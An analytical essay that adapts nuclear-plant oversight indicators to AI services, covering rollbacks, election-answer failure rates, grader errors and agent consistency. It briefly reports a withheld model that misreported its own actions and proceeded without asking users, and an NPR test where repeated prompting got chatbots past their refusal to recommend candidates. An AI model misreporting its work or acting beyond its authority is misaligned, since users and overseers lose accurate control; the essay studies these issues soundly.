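Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes two cases in which xAI reversed changes to Grok's instructions.

In February, Grok's instructions changed so that it would stop naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed the new instructions and blamed a staff member who had previously worked at OpenAI. But Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer, which suggests that xAI may have had other ways of steering them. After a rollback, a provider should repeat the questions that exposed the fault, because restoring the old instructions may not restore the old behaviour.

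The May case began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to an xAI post in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. Users and a *New York Times* reporter noticed the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that by the evening of 15 May xAI had said it had reversed an unauthorised change that bypassed its review process. The change was therefore live for less than two days.

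Two months later Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that brought back a set of old instructions. Staff saw the replies the next morning. xAI switched the bot off after the update had been live for 16 hours, then removed the old code.

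All three are forced rollbacks. Leaving out the unauthorised changes would exempt the ones the company controlled least, even if they arguably weren't releases. A reader who saw three rollbacks between February and July, all involving instructions, would have good reason to ask how xAI reviewed those instructions.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders count changes to them, but it may not have helped much in July, because a change to other code introduced the old instructions.

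### Cases from 2026

#### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon complained, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April, after 34 days. This counts as a forced rollback, though it is the least like a scram of these cases, because Anthropic had announced the change inside the product and users could switch back themselves.

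On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the reasoning was deleted again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and corrected it on 10 April, so this counts as a forced fix.

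On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between steps. Engineers later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that this instruction had lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic reverted it on 20 April, which counts as a second forced rollback.

Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. The count for those seven weeks would be two rollbacks and a forced fix for Claude Code and zero for the API, which is another reason to report each channel separately.

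#### A rollback that came undone

OpenAI describes an outage, apparently in July 2026, in which a faulty configuration blocked logins to ChatGPT, the API and Codex, its programming tool. Engineers rolled back the configuration and restored service by about 2:50 a.m. Pacific time. A bug in the deployment system then let an automated process reinstall the same configuration. Engineers rolled it back again, and everything was working by about 4:58 a.m.

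OpenAI's two disruptions could count as one forced rollback or two. Under the nuclear guideline, opening a breaker by mistake and then closing it again counts as two power changes. By the same logic, OpenAI had two forced rollbacks. Counting two also seems more useful, because the second disruption exposed a separate weakness in how OpenAI kept withdrawn configurations out of service.

#### A fix without an explanation

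AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes posts by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex. On 15 May he said his team was investigating reports of worse performance from GPT-5.5. The next morning he said they had "found and fixed two issues" that could explain a decline over about 48 hours, but no formal explanation followed.

The number of rollbacks here could be zero, one or two. In such cases the provider should record every unexplained repair as a forced fix. If releases caused the faults, the total number of failed releases will then be correct whether or not the repairs were rollbacks.

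#### A government order

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States but did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter from the Commerce Department.

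Fable 5 had been available to the public for only three days. Anthropic said the government apparently believed it had learned of a way to bypass the model's restrictions (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*, 2026).

If such a bypass existed and prompted the order, the withdrawal resembles a regulator shutting a reactor because of faulty equipment, which counts against the plant. If not, it is closer to a political closure of a working reactor. An outsider couldn't tell in June which was the case, so the event belongs on the separate line for government orders, with a note that Anthropic went further than the order required. Customers would still want to know about it, because they lost access to the models either way.

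#### A release that never happened

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the model had got worse in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user.

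The 2026 decision wasn't a rollback, because no customer had used the model, and counting it as one would make OpenAI's record look worse for catching the problem in time. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o case, OpenAI said it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block a launch, and promised to change this. The 2026 decision suggests that it did, but a count of rollbacks would show that improvement only as a zero.

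### Dividing by hours or by releases

Suppose that two providers each ran a service for a full year of 8,760 hours.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced rollbacks | 3 | 2 |
| Releases | 60 | 10 |
| Rollbacks per 7,000 live hours | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Rollbacks per 100 releases | 5 | 20 |

A's customers went through more rollbacks, but each release from B was four times as likely to fail. With so few events, chance could explain either difference. A customer choosing a service will care more about the hourly rate. The rate per release is better for judging how well a provider tests its work, so a report should include both rates and the raw numbers.

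Established services run nearly all the time, so their live hours barely differ. Their rate per 7,000 hours is the yearly count multiplied by 0.8, so a yearly count would work just as well. Live hours do matter for new products. If the withdrawal of Fable 5 after three days counted as a forced rollback, its rate would be 97 per 7,000 live hours. An AI report could avoid such figures by adopting the NRC's minimum of 2,400 hours, which is 100 days of continuous service.

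Releases are harder to count because the provider decides what counts as one. If B had split its ten releases into forty smaller ones and still rolled back two, its rate would have fallen from 20 to 5 per 100. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year. If those five include the April update, which it withdrew, the rate was 20 per 100 releases, or about 0.8 per 7,000 live hours. Outsiders couldn't have worked out the per-release rate at the time, because OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

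The failure rate is much lower if every software version is counted. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April, or up to 15 releases in ten days. At that pace there would have been about 70 releases between 4 March and 20 April, and the three failures would be about 4% of them. But most of those versions probably did little to change the model's answers.

The releases in the denominator must also be the same kind as the failures. Anthropic's faults in 2025 all came from changes to routing, server settings and other software, not from new models. A large provider may make such changes many times a day, so combining them with model launches would produce a tiny percentage from which readers could learn little about either. Separate rates would be better for new models, for instructions and settings, and for the software that runs the models.

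### The software industry's change failure rate

Software companies already use a figure like this, the change failure rate. DORA, a long-running research programme on how companies deliver software, now calls it the change fail rate. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines it as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention after release, probably a rollback or a "hotfix" (a quick repair). The rate therefore counts forced fixes as well as forced rollbacks.

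The software company Swarmia gives a different version, which counts a change if it degrades the service and "subsequently" needs a remedy, including a fix forward. The reasoning-effort setting that Anthropic restored after 34 days would count under this version. It may not count under DORA's version, because nobody treated the problem as needing immediate intervention. Swarmia's version suits AI better because a decline in the quality of answers can take weeks to confirm.

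DORA has two related measures. Deployment rework rate, added in 2024, is the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident in live use. Failed deployment recovery time is how long a provider takes to recover after a bad release. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that this second measure replaced a broader one in 2023 because the old definition mixed bad releases with outside causes such as a data-centre outage. The government order against Anthropic would distort a rollback figure in the same way, so it should stay on its own line.

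Harvey advises teams to use these measures to improve over time, not to compete with others, and warns that comparing very different applications can mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking a programming tool against a chatbot. Comparing two programming tools seems reasonable if the same definition of a release is used for both. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly reflect how each company numbers its versions.

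### Measuring time to withdrawal

For every failed release, a provider should publish when the release went live, when the provider detected the fault, and when the fault stopped affecting the last customer. The times below come from the companies' accounts, and some are estimates.

| Rollback | Release to detection | Detection to withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 3 days | About 2 days | About 5 days |
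| Claude's stray characters, 2025 | 8 days | Same day | 8 days |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 7 to 13 hours | 3 to 9 hours | 16 hours |
| Claude Code's lower effort, 2026 | Probably days | About a month | 34 days |
| Claude Code's word limits, 2026 | 4 days | Same day | 4 days |

Detection time is the least reliable of the three times because it depends on what a provider accepts as evidence. Anthropic rolled back the configuration behind the stray characters on the day it identified the problem, but users had been complaining about Claude's answers for days. Counting the first credible complaint as detection would shorten the measured time to detection and lengthen the time from detection to rollback, without changing the total.

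Duration alone overstates the severity of faults that affected few people. Multiplying duration by the share of requests affected gives the equivalent number of days at full exposure. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days and at most 16% for another six, which is equivalent to at most 1.2 days. The GPT-4o update reached everyone and lasted about four days after its rollout finished, so its exposure was at least three times as high, although the routing fault lasted about six times as long.

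Exposure doesn't measure how bad the answers were. Most Claude Code users kept the lower effort setting, which amounts to at least 17 days at full exposure, compared with less than one for Grok in July 2025. Yet few people would say that slightly weaker programming help did more harm than Grok's praise for Hitler. A short description of the fault should therefore accompany the numbers.

### Keeping the count from delaying withdrawals

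As with manual scrams, penalising every rollback could lead providers to delay withdrawals that customers need, and the risk may be greater for AI. If a reactor crew hesitates for too long, an automatic system shuts the reactor down. In the AI cases above, people appear to have made every withdrawal, so no automatic system would have acted if they had delayed.

After lowering the default effort setting in Claude Code, Anthropic spent part of that month making the setting easier for users to see and change, and restored the old default only after more complaints. Nothing suggests that Anthropic delayed the rollback to protect its reputation, but a company that did delay for that reason could behave in exactly the same way.

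A regulator could publish the count without penalizing providers for it. This would remove one source of pressure, but customers and journalists would still rank providers by the count. It would make the least difference in notorious cases such as Grok's, which become public anyway. Providers have more to gain from hiding faults that few users have noticed.

Reporting precautionary withdrawals separately would encourage providers to act on early signs of trouble. A withdrawal would count as precautionary if the provider acted before confirming a fault and found none in, say, the next 30 days. Without such a deadline, a provider could call almost any rollback a precaution.

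Rollbacks can be difficult to classify as forced or precautionary. In its full account of the compiler bug, Anthropic called the Sonnet 4 rollback a precaution. It had earlier reported in a status entry that the bug affected some Sonnet 4 requests, which would make the rollback forced. A provider that reclassifies a rollback should leave the original classification visible and explain the change.

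Reporting the time to withdrawal does the most to discourage delay, because waiting makes one of the provider's figures worse. A regulator that wants a threshold should set it on the total time from release to withdrawal or repair, not on the number of rollbacks. A threshold on the time since detection would give providers a reason not to look for faults. A threshold on total time can penalize a provider that made an honest effort to find a subtle fault, but the provider can shorten that time by testing live answers more often, which would have helped in most of these cases.

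## Measuring failures while the AI service is running

Nobody has to check whether a megawatt-hour is correct, but an AI service can answer every request on time and still tell a voter the wrong registration deadline. Its availability would be 100%. To cover wrong answers, a report needs a separate figure:

Failure rate = failed tasks ÷ tasks attempted

The nuclear rules offer little help with either count. Whoever calculates the rate has to settle six things and publish them with the result:

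1. what the task is, and which results count as failures
2. how to grade failures by severity
3. the exposure, such as requests, tasks or hours of work
4. whether to sample real use or run fixed test cases
5. who or what grades the results, and how often the grader is wrong
6. the conditions of use, such as the product, model version, language and date

### A test of voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of what chatbots tell voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarised the results up to October. The researchers put questions about 63 close races to seven chatbots and AI search tools and collected 151,872 answers. They copied the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording is what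 people type into a search engine, though perhaps not what they would ask a chatbot.

In an October sample of answers from seven chatbots, 13.9% of those about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR a week later in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were faulty, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The combined figure therefore describes no single chatbot well. It also doesn't measure how often voters received wrong answers, which depends on how many people use each chatbot.

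Other researchers tested chatbots' answers about elections in 2026 and got very different rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covers six models, and the figures below are for its general questions in English.

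| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | Any fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, September | Incomplete, unclear, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| ISD, September | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| IFPG, October | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
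| IFPG, October | Could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step | 5.9% |

Forum AI's two failure rates come from the same study and differ by more than 50 percentage points only because they are based on different definitions of failure. The 90% rate is of very little use to someone who wants to know how often chatbots get facts wrong.

ISD and IFPG found similar shares of outdated or inaccurate answers but graded their severity differently. ISD considered all 12% capable of meaningfully misleading people. IFPG put only 5.9% of answers in its comparable group, or about two in five of the errors it found. IFPG's grade is easier to check because it is based on specific consequences. Two people reviewing the same wrong date would probably agree on whether it could make a voter miss a deadline.

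Reports should list refusals separately from errors. When IFPG asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Suppose a chatbot declines 30 questions out of 100 and gets 7 wrong. Its error rate is 7% of questions or 10% of answers, but 37 questions got no usable answer. If a report gives only the error rate, a provider can lower that rate by having the chatbot refuse difficult questions.

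### Why the channel belongs in the definition

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, pointing out that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026, summarizing NPR's article). IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. That check was internal, so an outsider can't settle the dispute.

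Tests through the API and through a provider's own app are likely to give somewhat different results, because the app adds instructions and tools that an API request may lack. One of these tools is web search, which matters a great deal for questions about deadlines, because a model that doesn't search relies on training data that may predate the latest rules. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of more than 200 election prompts, each in three wordings, in which two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a partnership with Democracy Works to show voting and registration details inside ChatGPT. A test through the API would probably miss that feature.

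A voter uses the app, while a company building a voter guide uses the API, and each needs the failure rate for the product it depends on. In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models through APIs and rated half of the responses inaccurate. They warned in a Las Vegas Sun article that APIs don't always give the same answers as the chatbot websites. The simplest remedy is to run the same questions through both channels on the same days and publish both rates.

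Follow-up questions can change the result even more. NPR ran its own test with three invented voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, each asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. Every chatbot declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often said the user was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. The chatbots produced lists in none of the 15 cases on the first attempt and in 8 of the 15 after follow-up prompts.

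OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to treat 8 in 15 as an everyday failure rate. But being in a hurry is common, and a rule that fails under that pressure is weak. A report should show results under pressure separately from results for ordinary questions.

### Requests, tasks or hours

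When a chatbot answers single questions, a request and a task are nearly the same thing. An AI agent uses a model to carry out a job through a series of actions, such as searching files or issuing refunds, and may need 40 requests to finish one task. If 1% of requests go wrong and any mistake ruins the task, 33% of tasks fail. In practice agents correct many of their mistakes, so a provider can't calculate the task failure rate from the request failure rate, or the reverse, and should count the outcomes of whole tasks.

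Counting failures per hour of work suits agents that run continuously, such as those that watch a computer network for intruders. When agents do separate tasks, this measure favours slow ones. Suppose two agents each fail one task in 20, but one completes ten tasks an hour and the other two. The fast agent has 0.5 failures an hour and the slow one 0.1, although a customer with 100 tasks would get five failures from either.

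The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, based on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. If the service failed 10% of election tasks and 2% of all others, a rise in the election share from 0.51% to 5% would raise the overall failure rate from 2.04% to 2.4% without any change to the model.

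A provider can publish a failure rate for each main type of task, along with an overall rate that uses the same weights every quarter. The weights can come from an analysis like Anthropic's, whose topic counts show how often people ask about elections. Those counts measure exposure, so somebody would also have to grade the answers to get a failure rate.

### Real use or fixed test cases

Grading a random sample of real tasks is the most direct way to find out how often customers get bad results. But a person or a machine has to read private conversations to do the grading, and often can't tell what the right answer was. Rare tasks also hardly appear in the sample. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations in Anthropic's analysis, which would be at most about 25 in a sample of 250,000. Even if all 25 were graded perfectly, a fault that affected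 one such request in 50 would probably not show up.

With fixed test cases, researchers can test rare tasks as often as they like, know the correct answers in advance, and repeat the same questions after every release. But developers may tune a model to a test they know, and a fixed test misses problems its designers didn't think of. All the error rates for election answers above come from prepared questions, so they are closer to a regular inspection than to a record of what happened to users.

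Providers would probably do best to use fixed cases to detect changes from day to day and a smaller sample of real use to estimate how many customers are affected. Some failures in real use become visible later without a grader, such as when a customer disputes a refund or a programmer undoes the agent's changes. Providers should count these too, though customers won't notice every mistake.

### Checking the graders

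A grader can make more mistakes than the service it grades. τ-bench, for example, tests how an agent deals with simulated airline customers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They found that agents were clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents also appeared better at judging their own work on the sound tasks, because the faulty keys had made confident, correct answers look overconfident.

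Automatic graders cause particular trouble when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If 1% of answers are really bad, it reports a failure rate of 5.85%, and about 85% of the failures it reports are false. A provider that knows both error rates can correct the result:

True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

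Here that gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the provider believes the rate is 5.5% when it is really 5%, the corrected figure drops to 0.4%. People should therefore regrade a random sample of the answers, including some that the grader passed, and the report should state how often they disagreed with the grader.

### Failure rates and the time between failures

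Reliability engineers often report the inverse of the failure rate, called mean time between failures (MTBF). It is operating time divided by the number of failures, so an agent that fails 20 times in 1,000 hours has an MTBF of 50 hours. If failures are independent and their rate is constant, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−t ÷ MTBF). This agent would have an 82% chance of completing a ten-hour job without a failure.

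Measuring the time between failures makes little sense for a service that does many tasks at once. If a service handles a million tasks an hour and fails one in a thousand, its mean time between failures is 3.6 seconds. When traffic doubles, that falls to 1.8 seconds, even though each task is as likely to succeed as before. The mean number of tasks between failures would be a better measure, because it stays at 1,000.

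The assumption that failures are independent is harder to justify. Two pumps in different plants usually fail for separate reasons, but every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. In one of IFPG's examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. If 10,000 people asked and got the same wrong dates, one fault would have caused 10,000 failures.

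The same average failure rate can affect customers in different ways. Suppose a service fails on 1% of tasks and each customer uses it 20 times. If failures are independent, about 18% of customers will have at least one. But if the service fails only on one type of task, which 1% of customers do every time and the rest never do, those 1% will have 20 failures each and the rest will have none. A report should therefore give the number of distinct faults as well as the number of failed tasks. Repeated failures from one fault also provide less information about the true failure rate than the same number of independent failures, so confidence limits that assume independence will be too narrow.

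The failure rate isn't constant either. It changes with each release, and it can change between releases as the world changes. Mishra and colleagues call this "model drift" and give the example of a model that misreads people's moods on social media after slang changes. Similarly, if a court moves a voting deadline, an answer that was right in August can be wrong in October even though the model hasn't changed. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* therefore suggests that an AI system may go through several overlapping bathtub curves, whereas an MTBF is meaningful only along the flat part of one. Providers should calculate failure rates separately for each version and over short periods.

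### Average success and consistency in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt to measure agents' reliability separately from their average success. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and defined twelve metrics in four groups. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent tried every task five times.

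The repeated runs matter because an average can hide what happens on each task. The formula for outcome consistency is:

Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The table compares two hypothetical agents on ten tasks.

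| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Result over five runs | Always succeeds at eight tasks, always fails at two | Succeeds four times out of five at every task |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with at least one success | 80% | 100% |
| Tasks with five successes | 80% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Agent B may be more useful to a programmer who can see a bad result and run the task again. Agent A is safer for issuing refunds overnight, because its owner can learn which two tasks not to give it. An agent that fails at everything also gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

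The definition also has to include the number of runs. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success will sometimes succeed or fail every time by luck, and its expected consistency score is 0.2 instead of zero. More runs would lower that score, so two laboratories using different numbers of runs could get different scores for the same agent. An earlier preprint of the paper contained an error in the consistency calculation, so its scores shouldn't be mixed with those in the final version.

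The main results were as follows.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models coped well with failed tools and new formats. Many still stumbled over rewording |
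| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score combining the two | The match improved noticeably in recent models. The separation generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

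Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

The researchers used only two tests and connected the models to tools in only one way on each. Where they could, they turned off the randomness in models' answers, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and don't include the GPT-6 family or Claude Fable 5. These were laboratory runs, so they don't measure how often deployed agents fail, although a provider could repeat the same procedure every month on its live service.

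Rabanser and colleagues sensibly left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies the share of tasks with violations by their average severity (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high) and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one agent has eight low-severity violations in 100 tasks, while another has two low, one medium and one high. Both score 0.98. If the high-severity violation was deleting a customer's database, few customers would consider the agents equally safe. Separate counts for each severity level take longer to read than a single score, but readers are much less likely to misinterpret them.

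How much an agent's failures matter depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work. Providers should therefore report whether people reviewed the results before they took effect and, if so, count failures both before and after review. Otherwise, a service could appear more reliable than it is because customers caught its mistakes.

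### Counting quality faults as lost output

With a failure rate that somebody measures continuously, a quality fault can enter the loss accounting in much the same way as a reactor running at reduced power. The loss is the number of extra failures, compared with normal operation:

Quality loss = requests answered during the fault × (failure rate during the fault − baseline failure rate)

The hypothetical service in the availability example expected 1,000 million requests in a month, answered 984 million and had an unplanned loss of 1.1%. Suppose that a bad release raised its failure rate from 4% to 7% for three days, during which it answered about 98 million requests. The 3-point increase is a quality loss of roughly 3 million requests, or 0.3% of expected requests. Adding this raises the unplanned loss from 1.1% to 1.4%.

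A report should show quality loss on a separate line and give the unplanned loss with and without it, because the estimate is less certain than a count of error messages. Wrong answers also cause a different kind of harm, which can be worse. A voter who gets an error message can look up the deadline elsewhere, but one who gets a wrong date may not find out until it is too late. The report should therefore give the number of severe failures next to the quality loss.

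Everything depends on the baseline. As the faults in Claude's answers in 2025 showed, a decline can go on for weeks without ordinary tests detecting it. A usable baseline would need at least the following:

- **Regular measurement.** The provider runs the same cases every day, in each channel, and has results from before each release.
- **Dated answers.** Each case has a correct answer for a particular day. If a deadline moves, the answer key has to move with it.
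- **A threshold chosen in advance.** The provider decides before the period starts how large an increase counts as a fault. Otherwise it can dismiss each one as noise.
- **Some hidden cases.** An outside body keeps part of the test secret and replaces cases that become known.

Even researchers outside AI companies can take daily measurements on a large scale. Fortune (2025) describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day from July 2024 until the November election. They collected more than 16 million answers, enough for about 110 complete rounds. They were studying how chatbots present an election, and a change in the answers wasn't necessarily a fault. Kamala Harris had just become a presidential candidate when they began, so continuing to give the same answer to some questions would have been a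 fault.

A moving baseline would miss slow declines. If a provider compares each month only with the one before, its failure rate can rise by 0.3 percentage points a month for a year without crossing a one-point threshold, and end up 3.6 points higher. The provider should also compare each version with that version's first month. Neither comparison would detect a model that was poor from the start, which would have a high failure rate but no quality faults, so the provider also has to publish the baseline failure rate.

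Sometimes a provider lowers quality on purpose, for instance to make answers faster. If the change is permanent and the provider gives customers proper notice, it can set a new baseline, much as a reactor operator revises the reference power after a design change. It should publish the old baseline beside the new one. Without proper notice, the extra failures count as unplanned losses until the provider restores the earlier quality or the notice period it should have given has passed.

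## Choosing indicators, setting thresholds and comparing services

In 1998 an NRC task group selected the indicators for the new oversight process and decided how bad each one could get before the agency should react.

### Six tests for an indicator

According to the NRC, the group looked for indicators that:

- operators could measure objectively
- allowed for a threshold based on risk
- gave a reasonable sample of performance in their area
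- were a valid and verifiable sign of that performance
- would encourage the right actions by operators and the NRC
- would leave enough time to correct problems before they endangered the public

Some plausible indicators proved unsuitable, including leakage from the containment, the sealed building around a reactor. Plants already had to measure it, but some recorded the leakage they found before making repairs and others only what remained afterwards. A plant that had repaired a badly leaking valve could therefore have reported very little leakage. Plants could also take useful measurements only during outages, and most were so far below their limits that they would rarely have crossed a threshold.

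The group dropped NEI's proposed count of emergency system startups because, on past data, it flagged one plant out of 33, and that plant already stood out for its power changes. The group also dropped the share of emergency-planning repairs and corrections finished on time, because sites defined "on time" differently. It dropped the amount of emergency training as an indicator because finishing a course doesn't ensure good performance.

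A rejected indicator can become usable if it is defined more tightly. The group rejected the condition of emergency facilities as an indicator because it was too subjective. But since January 2025, the NRC has counted how often a plant loses an important emergency function for more than 168 hours without arranging a substitute. This count replaced an indicator of siren reliability, which was losing its purpose as local authorities moved to a national alert system.

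### Applying the tests to AI services

| Test | Availability | Rollback rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective measurement | Good, once providers agree on what a valid request is | Fair, because the provider decides what to call a rollback | Depends on the task and the grader |
| Threshold based on risk | Not yet, for most services | Not yet | Possible for narrow tasks where the cost of an error is known |
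| Reasonable sample | Excellent, since every request counts | Poor, with a handful of events a year | Good for the tasks in the test, no use for others |
| Valid and verifiable | Outsiders can send their own test requests | Outsiders see only what users notice or the provider announces | Outsiders can rerun any public cases |
| Encourages the right actions | Mostly | May delay withdrawals | May lead providers to tune the model to the test |
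| Leaves time to act | Little, since customers have already lost service | Little | More, if the provider tests every day |

Availability and the failure rate on defined tasks are good enough indicators to have thresholds. The rollback rate is not, but providers should still publish it because readers can learn from each rollback.

The actions an indicator will encourage are hard to predict. The NRC's emergency-drill indicator is the share of emergency decisions and notifications that staff get right and on time. A plant with a poor score can dilute its failures by holding extra drills. Some people at the NRC worried about this, but the agency allowed it because extra drills also prepare staff better. An AI provider can dilute its failures too, by adding easy cases to its test, but this helps nobody, so the mix of cases has to stay fixed.

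Another weakness of the drill indicator was that one well-rehearsed team could take every drill. The NRC therefore paired it with the share of key emergency staff who had taken part in a drill in the past two years. An AI report could similarly publish the share of real use that the tested task types cover alongside the failure rate. A failure rate of 1% means much less if the test covers only a fifth of what customers do.

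### Where the colour bands came from

The NRC places each indicator in one of four bands. Green is the normal range. White is outside that range but acceptable. Yellow is also acceptable, but with a significant loss of safety margin. Red is unacceptable, although some margin remains before the public faces undue risk. The bands for scrams are as follows.

| Band | Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Basis for the threshold |
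|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | |
| White | More than 3.0 | About 95% of plants had stayed in the green band |
| Yellow | More than 6.0 | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Red | More than 25.0 | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

#### The 95% rule

In *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Travers (1999) explained to the NRC's commissioners how the staff set thresholds. The staff took each plant's worst recorded value and chose a round number that about 95% of plants had not exceeded.

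They could have used the mean plus two standard deviations, but a few very bad plants would then have made the threshold more lenient. Suppose that 19 AI services each lose 2 hours a month and another loses 60. The mean plus two standard deviations is about 30 hours, so a service could lose fifteen times as much as its typical competitor and still pass. A percentile isn't affected by how bad the worst service is. (The NRC did use the mean plus one standard deviation for power changes.)

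The evidence for the 3.0 threshold was slightly inconsistent. Travers cited both an average of 2.1 scrams per reactor-year and a record of nearly all plants staying below three. But if every reactor had a rate of 2.1, about one in six would have four or more scrams in any given year by chance alone. The average probably came from an earlier period when scrams were more frequent.

#### The risk models

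Core damage means serious damage to the reactor's fuel. Engineers estimate its frequency with a model that combines how often events disturb the plant with how likely each safety system is to fail when needed. To find the yellow and red thresholds, NRC staff and contractors raised the frequency of ordinary scrams in these models until the risk rose by the chosen amounts. They left rare and dangerous events, such as a major coolant leak, at their usual frequency because any such event would probably lead to an inspection anyway.

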